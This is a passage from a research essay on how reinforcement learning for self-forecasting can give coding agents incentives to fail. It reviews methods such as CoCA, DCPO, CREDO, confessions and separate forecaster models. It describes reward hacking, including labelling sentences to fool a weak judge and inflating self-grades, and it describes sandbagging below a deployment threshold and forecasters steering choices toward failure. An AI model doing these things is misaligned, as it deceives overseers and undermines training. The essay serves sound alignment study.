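Nobody has to read a coding agent's forecasts while it trains, so hiding them also lets it learn from every attempt, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle learns only from its occasional erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could anticipate that people will read the second one's answer. Similarly, hiding one forecast from the working agent helps little if the system shows it another from a second copy.

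An oracle affects the world only through its answers, but a coding agent also writes the patch. If the agent submits an empty patch and its hidden copy forecasts a 0% chance of success, the forecast is still perfectly accurate. Hiding the forecast, like asking for it after the work is submitted, prevents it from influencing the work. But if the reward for accurate forecasts is also used to train how the agent does the work, both methods leave the agent with an incentive to fail.

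### Could a model infer the loop anyway?

Critics of counterfactual oracles have also argued in online discussions that a very capable model might work out that its forecasts will affect the world once people read them, even if it never saw this happen in training. It could then choose a self-fulfilling forecast the first time someone reads one.

The reply relies on *credit assignment*, the part of training that determines which behaviour a reward strengthens. If nobody looks at a forecast until its outcome is settled, none of the forecasts used in training can have influenced their own outcomes, so training never rewards the model for using such influence. Knowing that the influence exists doesn't give the model a reason to use it, so the objection also has to assume that the model acquired a goal served by that influence in some other way. One participant found this far-fetched and considered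 other risks from AI agents more pressing.

The reply is fairly convincing for forecasts that people read, but it doesn't address the incentive to submit bad work. If the forecast reward applies to the whole attempt, the agent can encounter the connection between failure and an accurate forecast throughout training, without having to infer it.

### What waiting costs

The main drawback of a late forecast is that it can't save any work. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with two methods: CoCA, where the model forecasts before answering, and RLCR, where it forecasts afterward. They then measured how many tokens the model wrote before stating its confidence under each method.

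| Test questions | Tokens, CoCA | Tokens, RLCR | Accuracy, CoCA | Accuracy, RLCR | AUROC, CoCA | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 840 | 49.9% | 49.0% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Code | 10 | 209 | 77.5% | 74.5% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Factual | 10 | 122 | 29.0% | 25.2% | 0.70 | 0.67 |

On mathematics, the late forecasts separated right answers from wrong ones much better, perhaps because working through a problem reveals how hard it is. On code and factual questions, the early forecasts were slightly better. Early forecasts save tokens only if the system acts on them, for example by stopping or by sending the question to a stronger model. Stopping on 30 out of 100 mathematics questions of average length would save roughly 25,000 tokens.

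A coding agent could save more because its attempts are longer. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, an attempt could take about 15 minutes. The late forecast itself can also be expensive. Reviewing a finished patch took an average of 12.7 steps and cost $0.23, while a more critical review that searched for bugs took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52.

Early forecasts are useful only if they are accurate enough to act on. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and it could solve about half the tasks. GPT-4.1 barely changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half and made more money, although it didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve.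 All the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

### Does a later forecast know more?

Evidence is mixed on whether agents forecast their success better after seeing their own work. Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They asked each model for a forecast after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, and again after it submitted its solution. The final forecasts separated successes from failures significantly better than the first ones for only four of the ten models.

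All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their forecasts were more informative in the early steps, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. Then they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting level. Several recovered significantly when they reflected on the finished solution, which is a reason to ask for a forecast after submission rather than near the end of the work.

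Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts made before the work were slightly better than forecasts made after reviewing the patch. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. In one case where the patch failed, the early forecaster had given a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting, while a reviewer that saw the plausible-looking patch gave 82%.

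When separate copies of the models judged the work in progress, their confidence mostly fell. The average forecast from Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop averaged 46 percentage points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed, so a system that stopped work after a drop in confidence would have stopped many successful attempts. These copies judged another copy's partial work, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working model itself, which may explain why confidence moved in opposite directions in the two studies.

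The wording of a late question can matter as much as its timing. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but did not rise for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one case, a reviewer without that instruction gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that added a missing field to a search. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance. Neither study trained its models to forecast, so an agent trained on late forecasts might make better use of what it can see.

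### Learning more from surprising results

A late forecast can also guide training without earning a reward. In the method of Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, the model completes an action and then answers a separate prompt about whether it succeeded, before seeing the verifier's result. It can predict success, predict failure or say that it is unsure. The method compares this prediction with the result and decides how strongly to train on the attempt:

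| Forecast | Result | Weight of the training update |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Pass | 1 |
| Success | Fail | 1 + α |
| Failure | Pass | 1 + α |
| Failure | Fail | 1 |

α, usually 1, sets how much extra weight a surprising result gets. An "unsure" answer also gets a weight of 1. A failure the agent foresaw therefore counts as an ordinary failure, with no bonus for the correct forecast.

This largely avoids the incentive to fail when the underlying method is GRPO with a task reward. The weight is always positive, so it can make an update larger or smaller but can't turn a penalty for failing into a reward. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and stay zero after weighting. A predicted failure receives a smaller penalty than a surprising one, half as large when α is 1, but a pass is still better than either.

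Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on single-step tasks with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In this test, the method was built on self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct solution guides the training. The table shows average accuracy and the share of predicted successes that failed, both measured at the end of training.

| Training method | Accuracy, chemistry | Failed despite predicted success, chemistry | Accuracy, tool use | Failed despite predicted success, tool use |
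|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation alone | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Extra weight on random attempts | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| Extra weight on all failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Prospective Hindsight, α = 1 | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |

Accuracy didn't fall, and the model made fewer confident mistakes. On chemistry, however, giving extra weight to every failure worked almost as well, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on the forecasts. The forecasts seem to have mattered more on tool use.

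Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might appear well calibrated by avoiding difficult but necessary tasks, and they rely on the task reward to prevent this. Their experiments with longer conversations show a related problem. With GRPO and α at 2, only 2.5% of predicted successes failed, the lowest rate for GRPO, but the model had begun to predict failure almost every time. Its forecasts were still right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.5% without Prospective Hindsight, so their near uselessness could not be seen from either figure. The model's work was about as good as without Prospective Hindsight, with an average score of 68.6, but worse than with α at 1, when it scored 75.8.

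## Rewarding the forecast and the work separately

A developer can also keep the forecast reward away from the work. The training code marks which tokens did the work, such as the commands a coding agent ran and the patch it wrote, and which tokens state the forecast. It then computes one advantage from the task reward and another from the forecast reward, and applies each only to its own tokens. The update from one attempt becomes

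A(work) × [sum of ∇ log π over the work tokens] + A(forecast) × [sum of ∇ log π over the forecast tokens]

Here π is the probability the model gave to a token, and ∇ log π is the direction to change the model's parameters to raise that probability. Basic GRPO uses the same formula but with one advantage for both sums.

The earlier group of four attempts at one bug shows the difference. R and λ are both 1, and a shared reward is the sum of the task reward and the forecast reward.

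| Attempt | Forecast | Outcome | Shared reward: every token | Separate rewards: work tokens | Separate rewards: forecast tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 70% | Pass | +0.96 | +1.00 | +0.41 |
| Patch | 70% | Pass | +0.96 | +1.00 | +0.41 |
| Patch | 70% | Fail | −1.36 | −1.00 | −1.70 |
| Request for information | 5% | Fail | −0.55 | −1.00 | +0.88 |

With a shared reward, the request for information gets less than half the penalty of the honest patch that failed, because the request's forecast was accurate. With separate rewards, both failures get the same penalty for the work. Training still reinforces the 5% forecast, but only in the tokens that state it. The model learns to forecast 5% after such a request, but isn't encouraged to make the request.

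Separate rewards help most when every attempt fails. Suppose an agent fails all four attempts at a harder bug. It forecasts a 40% chance of success on two attempts, 20% on the third, and 0% on the fourth, which it refuses to try. Under a shared reward, every token of the refusal gets an advantage of +1.26. With separate rewards, the four task rewards are equal, so the work tokens get an advantage of zero and training changes only the forecasts.

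The work tokens are now trained only on R × c, so they receive no reward for failure, even if λ is larger than R. Task dominance was necessary only because both rewards were applied to the same tokens.

### Timing and channel together

A reward for the forecast can directly affect the work in two ways. It can make the tokens the agent produced while doing the work more or less likely. Separate rewards for the forecast and the work prevent this. The reward can also reinforce a forecast that changed the work written after it, so the agent should be asked for its forecast only after its submission is locked.

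| | Shared reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the work | The reward trains the work tokens, and a forecast can earn more by changing the work | The reward doesn't train the work tokens, but a forecast can still earn more by changing the work |
| Forecast after the submission is locked | The reward trains the work tokens, but the forecast can't change the work | Neither happens |

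Only a late forecast with its own reward closes both routes. RLCR asks late but shares the reward.

Separate rewards can make an early forecast more harmful. In Chan's formula, if the starting chance of success is 40%, the influence is 0.5, and R and λ are both 1, the best report depends on which reward the forecast tokens receive. With the shared reward, the best report is 100%, because confidence improves the patch. With only the Brier reward, the best report is 0%, and the agent then succeeds 20% of the time. Separating the rewards removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it also removes the task reward that discouraged a low forecast.

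The reward on the work tokens, however, trains the model to produce a passing patch whatever it forecast, so a low forecast may have less influence on the work as training continues.

### Scoring the forecast against the group

CoCA, the method of Li and colleagues, combines an early forecast with separate rewards. After G attempts at one question, each with its own stated confidence s, the algorithm computes

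answer reward = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

confidence reward = −(s − p̂)²

where p̂ is the share of the G attempts that were right. It subtracts the group average from each reward, divides by that reward's own standard deviation, and applies the two advantages to their own tokens. As in ordinary GRPO, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability.

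The target p̂ suits an early forecast because it estimates p, the chance of success before the work starts. It also weakens the incentive to steer, because a forecast can change the outcome of only its own attempt, a small part of the average. Suppose there are 16 attempts, the starting chance is 40%, the influence is 0.5, and the forecasts on the other 15 attempts are honest. The best report is then 39.98%, compared with 0% when the forecast is scored against the outcome of its own attempt alone.

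This protection is weaker when all the forecasts in a group move together. Suppose a forecast of 10% makes the model succeed 10% of the time, and a forecast of 90% makes it succeed 90% of the time. If all 16 attempts forecast 10%, their average success rate will be close to 10% and every forecast will score well. Using group averages removes most of the reward for moving towards a more predictable outcome, but it doesn't move the model away from a low forecast that is already self-fulfilling.

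Li and colleagues compared CoCA with a joint version that applied both rewards to the whole response. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each version on mathematics problems for half an epoch.

| Test questions | Accuracy, joint | Accuracy, segmented | ECE, joint | ECE, segmented | AUROC, joint | AUROC, segmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.75% | 49.90% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
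| Code | 77.41% | 77.49% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Factual | 29.20% | 28.95% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The joint version was more accurate on mathematics and about equal elsewhere, so the results don't show that separate rewards protected accuracy. At these weights, a shared reward didn't cause the model to give up. The mathematics gap may be chance, because two of the four test sets are competitions with 30 problems each, and three or four extra correct answers on one of them would account for it. The clearest benefit of separate rewards was on code, which was absent from the training data and where the joint version's forecasts barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

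Li and colleagues compared CoCA with training on correctness alone, without a forecast, using three model sizes and three subjects. CoCA was less accurate in eight of the nine comparisons. Most of the losses were between one and three points, but the smallest model scored 46.7% on code with CoCA and 57.2% without it. The confidence reward was not applied to the answer tokens, so it could not have lowered accuracy directly. The written forecast may have affected the answer that followed, or training the forecast may have changed parameters that the answers also use. Some of the smaller losses could be run-to-run variation.

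### Separate rewards for a late forecast

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes DCPO, a method in which the model reasons, answers and then states its confidence. A mask applies the correctness advantage only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence advantage only to the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the attempt's own outcome, which is specific but noisy, and the group's success rate, which is steadier but the same for every answer to the question.

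A shared reward can also reduce accuracy without any deliberate failure. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer high-confidence answers. If confidence is even slightly informative about correctness, those are the answers most likely to be right, so the update that improves calibration partly opposes the update that improves accuracy. The proof assumes that each response has a fixed confidence, so it leaves out the better solution of giving the same answer with lower confidence.

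Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with eight attempts per problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. The model trained only on correctness scored 60.4% when it just answered, and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. Part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from having to state a confidence at all.

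The most direct test removed the separation and kept the rest of DCPO. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose to 0.258. This supports separate rewards, but a second test makes the size of the effect uncertain. It kept the separation and dropped the group average from the confidence target, which affects only the reward for the confidence tokens. Accuracy still fell to 58.7%, so a change to the forecast reward can evidently move accuracy by about two points, either through shared parameters or by chance.

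In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, another team (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later trained Qwen3-8B three times with each of these methods and averaged the results over seven mathematics and four code test sets.

| Training method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, code | ECE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR (shared reward) | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
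| DCPO (separate rewards) | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

The accuracy results agree with those of Ma and colleagues. RLCR lost two to three points of accuracy, while DCPO stayed close to correctness-only training. But the calibration results differ from theirs, because here RLCR's forecasts were better calibrated than DCPO's on both subjects.

DCPO's scoring rule may be partly responsible. It penalizes the absolute difference between forecast and target, which isn't a proper scoring rule, although the team's theorem about honest forecasts assumes a strictly proper one. Suppose the target is the average of the attempt's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the group's success rate, the group solved 60% of its attempts, and the model is 70% sure of its answer. The target will be 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 80%.

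### Reading the forecast from token probabilities

Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, doesn't have the model write a number. They add two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and a short written analysis of what might be wrong with it, the model has to produce one of the two. The forecast is the relative probability of the pair at that position:

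q = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

If the model gives the "high" token a probability of 0.6 and the "low" token 0.2, the forecast is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, whichever token the model then produces.

When the model writes its forecast as a number, the training algorithm can reinforce a better forecast only after an attempt happens to state one. CREDO uses a *differentiable readout*, which makes the forecast q a smooth function of the model's parameters. The algorithm can therefore calculate which parameter change would bring q closer to the target and make that change directly.

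The calculation treats the target as a fixed number, so it uses only the accuracy term that Treutlein and Hudson identified and ignores any effect of the forecast on the outcome. In CREDO this hardly matters, because the answer is already complete when the forecast is made. Placing the same readout before the work could produce early forecasts that aren't rewarded for steering the outcome, but Fan and colleagues didn't test that.

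The readout also gives finer-grained forecasts. Written forecasts cluster on a few numbers, which limits where a user can set a cut-off for accepting answers. On code, DCPO's forecasts took only ten distinct values, and about half of all answers received the highest one. CREDO's forecasts took 932 distinct values.

CREDO's target, like DCPO's, mixes the attempt's outcome with the group average, which pulls each forecast towards the average for the question. With the team's settings of equal weights and eight attempts, a model that is 90% sure of one answer to a question it usually gets right half the time scores best by reporting 72.5%. The 90% figure would be more useful to a user who wants to know about one particular patch.

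CREDO also uses the forecast to adjust how strongly each attempt trains the work. An attempt gets a weight above 1 if its result was far from the forecast and below 1 if the result was expected. In the group of four attempts above, with the team's code setting, the work advantage changes from −1.00 to −1.18 for the failed patch and to −0.86 for the request for information. The forecast therefore affects the work's training again, but as with Prospective Hindsight, the weight is always positive (here between 0.5 and 2), so failing never becomes better than passing.

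In one run, CREDO had 75.3% accuracy on mathematics and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 71.7% and 0.174 for correctness-only training with the same random seed. On code, CREDO had 61.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.052. Without the extra weighting, its accuracy was 72.1% on mathematics and 57.2% on code, close to the usual level for correctness-only training. The weighting therefore seems to explain the gain in accuracy, while separating the rewards only prevented a loss.

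The direct calculation accounts for much of the calibration. When Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them through a reward, ECE on mathematics was 0.262. They also tried a simpler method, training the model on correctness alone and adding a small extra output that learned to predict whether each answer was right. This came close to the full method on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.106, but its ECE on code was 0.125, more than twice CREDO's.

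### What separate rewards leave open

The mask determines which tokens a reward strengthens, but every token comes from the same parameters, so a change that makes the model more likely to write "5%" can also change how it writes code. Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that such effects can be large. In one test, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 69.6% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.6% on code when they stopped rewarding the written analysis. The model finishes its answer before it starts the analysis, so the effect must have come through the shared parameters, unless it was chance in a single run. Training the forecast seems to have improved the answers here, but it could also make them worse through the same parameters.

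Normalising the rewards separately also cancels λ in every group, because of the division by the group's spread, so setting λ to 1/3 or 2 makes no difference. Under a shared reward, λ cancels only when every attempt has the same outcome. To train the forecast more gently, a developer has to multiply its advantage by a small number after the normalisation, or leave out the division. CREDO has such a multiplier for its direct calculation, which the team set to 0.03.

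This matters most on hard tasks, where every attempt in a group often fails. Only the forecast tokens then get an update, so the forecast reward could be the main thing changing the model for long stretches of training. But there are few forecast tokens, which limits the effect.

The developer also has to separate the work from the forecast correctly. A coding agent may stop halfway through a task to write "this approach will probably fail" and then choose another approach. That sentence is part of the work because it affects the patch. If the mask labels it as forecast because it mentions the chance of failure, the forecast reward again trains tokens that can change the outcome. Marking everything before the submission as work avoids this. CoCA, DCPO and CREDO all train on single responses to mathematics or code problems, where the work and the forecast are easy to separate, so none of them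 tests the method on an agent that acts over many steps.

### Rewarding an honest report after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar separation in a much larger model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report on its own conduct. After the model answers, a system message asks for a *confession*, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the answer's reward, so the method belongs in the same cell of the table as DCPO.

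A confession reports whether the model followed its instructions, while a forecast gives only the chance that the tests will pass. A model that tampered with the tests could truthfully forecast a 99% chance of passing and still need to confess the tampering.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating on tests or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake.

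In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge often miscounted words, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The answers got worse while their scores improved. During the same training, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported almost every failure.

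The obvious objection is that the model is rewarded twice, once for a dishonest answer and again for admitting the dishonesty. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this description and compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained. If admitting a fault reduced the answer's reward, the model would have a reason to hide the fault.

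They also explain why the model wouldn't deceive the judge of its confession too. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also work half the time. But the model can point to evidence of what it did, so the judge may accept an honest confession far more than half the time. Honesty then earns more reward, even though the judge is no harder to fool than the tests.

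The rewards have to stay separate for the same reason. Barak and colleagues expect blatant misbehaviour to be the easiest to confess convincingly. If the confession reward also trained the answer, the model could earn it most reliably by cheating openly and admitting it, just as a coding agent can earn a perfect forecast reward with an empty patch. When the rewards are separate, a confession neither reinforces the cheating nor discourages it. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A developer who used confessions to decide which answers to penalize during training would connect the rewards again.

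Critics in online discussions doubt that honesty will stay the easier option when misbehaviour is subtle. If a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing that the model tampered with a measurement, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down, the model scores better by admitting a small fault and omitting the tampering. This problem affects self-forecasts less because they are scored against the verifier's result, not a judge's opinion of an explanation.

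There is little published evidence on whether the extra reward in confession training changes the main answers. OpenAI's post mentions a control model trained the same way without confessions, but gives no figures comparing the two models' answers. The answers did get worse in the letter-writing experiment, but the weak judge is enough to explain that.

Barak and colleagues' follow-up compares the confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to state that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, and changed little when it had behaved well. But training made full confessions less likely in one test, where the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of these cases, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below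 the threshold. A developer using confessions to find planned failures would need the model to state that reason.

### When the agent's own grade is the reward

All of these methods rely on something other than the agent to decide whether the work succeeded. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens without that check. They had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, complete a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came only from an external measure of quality. In a control condition, the reward came from the external measure and the models did not grade themselves.

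The results differed most when Llama summarised news articles. When the model's own grade was the reward, the average reward rose to about 0.95, while accuracy, measured by comparison with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on average. The gap was still about 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward. This means that much of the overconfidence didn't come from the incentive, though that condition also didn't reward accurate grades.

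This is the opposite of induced failure. A model that sets its own reward has no reason to fail or to do the work well, because a grade of 1 earns full reward for any answer. The update combined the answer and grade tokens, so a high grade reinforced whatever answer came before it. Separating the tokens wouldn't have fixed this, because a grade of 1 would still have earned the most reward. The forecast needs its own reward, which has to compare it with a result the agent doesn't control at the time of the forecast.

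Mistral inflated its grades without giving up on the task, still reaching about 75% accuracy on single-digit arithmetic. But Africa and Ting warn that even complete separation may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how people use its grades could inflate them to influence a decision about its deployment, even if no reward during training depended on them. Similarly, a coding agent could forecast 95% because it expects a high number to get its patch accepted.

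## Giving the forecast to a different model

A developer can also have a different model make the forecast. One model, the worker, writes the patch and receives R if it passes and nothing if it fails. A second model, the forecaster, states a probability q that the patch will pass and receives −(q − c)². The worker's expected reward is Rp, which rises with its chance of success, p, so it has no reason to fail. The forecaster would score best on patches that are certain to fail, but it doesn't write the patch and can't change p, so its best report is q = p.

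This goes further than separate rewards within one model, because the two rewards also train different parameters.

Some researchers call a forecaster that reads only the bug report an *assessor*. It can help decide whether to give the agent the job. A forecaster that also reads the finished patch can judge that patch.

### How the incentive can return

The incentive to fail returns if the forecaster and the worker share parameters and the forecast reward also trains the work. Damani and colleagues trained a model on correctness, then continued training it on the Brier score alone. When they applied this reward to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the written analysis of uncertainty and the stated confidence, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.0%. A forecaster that starts as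 a copy of the worker avoids this problem if the two then train separately.

The forecaster can also influence the outcome through messages to the worker. Suppose it comments on a draft patch that has a 40% chance of passing. Bad advice that makes the patch certain to fail raises the forecaster's expected reward from −0.24 to 0, so training would encourage such comments. The worker would learn from its own reward to ignore them, but perhaps only after many failures. Messages from the worker to the forecaster do less harm, because the worker's reward doesn't depend on the forecast. But if the developer rewards the worker for a high forecast instead of for passing the tests, the worker gains by writing patches that merely look right.

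The forecaster can also steer the outcome if the system uses its forecasts to choose what to submit. Developers have a good reason to use them this way, since Damani and colleagues got more accurate answers by sampling several and weighting each one's vote by the model's confidence than by taking a plain majority vote. But suppose a worker writes three patches and the system submits the one with the highest forecast. The first has a 60% chance of passing, the second has a 50% chance, and the third doesn't compile. If the forecaster is honest, the system submits the first patch and the forecaster loses 0.24 on average. If it instead forecasts 2% for the broken patch and 1% for the other two, the system submits the broken patch and the forecaster loses only 0.0004. During training, the developer can prevent this by testing all three patches and scoring all three forecasts.

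### What the split costs

The split shouldn't reduce task accuracy, because the worker trains as if nobody were forecasting. But it may produce worse forecasts and require more computation. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with three outside forecasters. Two were classifiers, each a full copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to read the question and the worker's solution and predict whether the answer was right. One was trained with the logarithmic score and the other with the Brier score. The third was a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a forecast from the worker's internal activations.

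| Forecaster | HotpotQA: ECE, AUROC | Six other datasets: ECE, AUROC | Mathematics: ECE, AUROC | Five other datasets: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, logarithmic score | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.33, 0.55 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.27, 0.57 |
| Linear probe | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.53 |
| Self-forecast (RLCR) | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.68 | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.25, 0.60 |

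The first pair of columns is for models trained on HotpotQA and the second for models trained on mathematics. On HotpotQA, the self-forecasts were somewhat better calibrated than the classifiers. On mathematics, the classifiers matched the self-forecasts' ECE and were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The self-forecasts were better on unfamiliar datasets by both measures, but the gap in ECE varied from 0.02 to 0.17 depending on the forecaster and the training data.

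Damani and colleagues say the classifiers take a lot of compute because a developer has to train and run two large models. The self-forecast also takes extra compute. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model wrote 249 tokens per question on average, compared with 92 for the model trained only on correctness. A classifier only has to read the solution, which is usually faster than writing the same amount of text. The probe takes almost no compute to run, but its forecasts were the least informative in every column.

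Li and colleagues tested forecasters that had to make their predictions before the worker started. The assessor, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw only the question. The probe, a small two-layer network, read the worker's internal activations. The table gives the AUROC of the assessor, the probe and CoCA's self-forecast, in that order, after training on mathematics.

| Worker | Mathematics | Code | Factual |
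|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 / 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 / 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.64 / 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 / 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.69 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.60 / 0.74 |

The outside forecasters' apparently clear lead on mathematics with the 7B worker depends on one small test set. Each figure averages several test sets, including a 30-problem competition on which the CoCA model solved only one problem. Its AUROC of 0.40 on that set depends entirely on where that one correct answer ranked. Without that set, the average is 0.82 for CoCA and 0.79 for each outside forecaster.

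In every row, the self-forecasts ranked answers better on code and factual questions. They were usually better calibrated there too, although the probe had the lower ECE on factual questions with the 7B worker (0.21 against 0.26). On code, the same probe had an ECE of 0.71. The worker solved 77% of those problems, so the probe forecast failure on most of the problems the worker solved.

Li and colleagues attribute such failures partly to outdated labels. An outside forecaster learns from a record of which questions the worker got right at one moment, but the worker keeps improving after that. A developer can avoid this by training the forecaster after the worker has finished training, as Damani and colleagues did. Their classifiers still did worse on unfamiliar datasets, so outdated labels can't be the whole explanation.

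### Does the worker know something an outsider can't see?

The main argument for self-forecasting is that the worker may have information about its attempt that the submission doesn't show. A coding agent might have guessed the name of a setting, or picked between two fixes that seemed about equally plausible. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model forecasting its own answers can draw on the internal representations that produced them. They also offer two explanations that don't involve private information: the RLCR model writes out its doubts before it forecasts, and it has to keep adjusting its forecasts as its answers improve. A developer could train a separate forecaster to do both.

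Their other results suggest that the written analysis accounts for much of the advantage. When they told the RLCR model to skip it, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the six other datasets. The classifier trained on the logarithmic score never wrote any analysis and did slightly better, at 0.07 and 0.24. The comparison is a little unfair to the RLCR model because it was trained with the analysis but tested without it.

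A model doesn't always forecast its own success better than a different model would. Damani and colleagues trained a model first on correctness, then only on its analysis and confidence. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, well below the classifiers' 0.65 and 0.66. The researchers suspect that a model already trained on correctness is a poor starting point for learning to forecast.

In a further experiment, Damani and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on plain solutions and another on solutions that included the RLCR model's analysis, with the final confidence figure removed. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference at 7 billion. A large enough classifier could apparently find most of the useful signs of doubt in the solution itself.

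Some evidence points to private knowledge. Someone who reads only the text can't see the probabilities a model gave to its answer's tokens. For the correctness-trained model, the average of these probabilities had the highest AUROC of any method on HotpotQA, 0.72, but was close to guessing on mathematics, at 0.52. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the worker and its assessor were both 1.5B models, yet the worker's forecasts had an AUROC 0.08 to 0.10 higher on all three subjects. Private knowledge could explain that gap, but so could the different training methods.

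A developer can give a separate forecaster some of this information, including the token probabilities and the full record of what the agent did. Both teams tested single responses to questions. An agent that works for an hour has more chances to form doubts that don't show up in its patch, but it also leaves a much longer record for the forecaster to read.

### Paying forecasters relative to each other

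Testing every option isn't possible when the forecasts are about plans and the worker can carry out only one. As in the earlier example of two repair methods, a forecaster can then lower its loss by talking the user out of the better plan. Suppose a quick fix works 10% of the time and a rewrite works 60% of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the user chooses the rewrite and the average loss is 0.24. If it forecasts 5% for the rewrite, the user chooses the quick fix and the average loss falls to 0.09.

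Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes this incentive by using at least two forecasters. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. With two forecasters, the Brier score and a chosen plan that succeeds with probability p, the first forecaster's expected payment is

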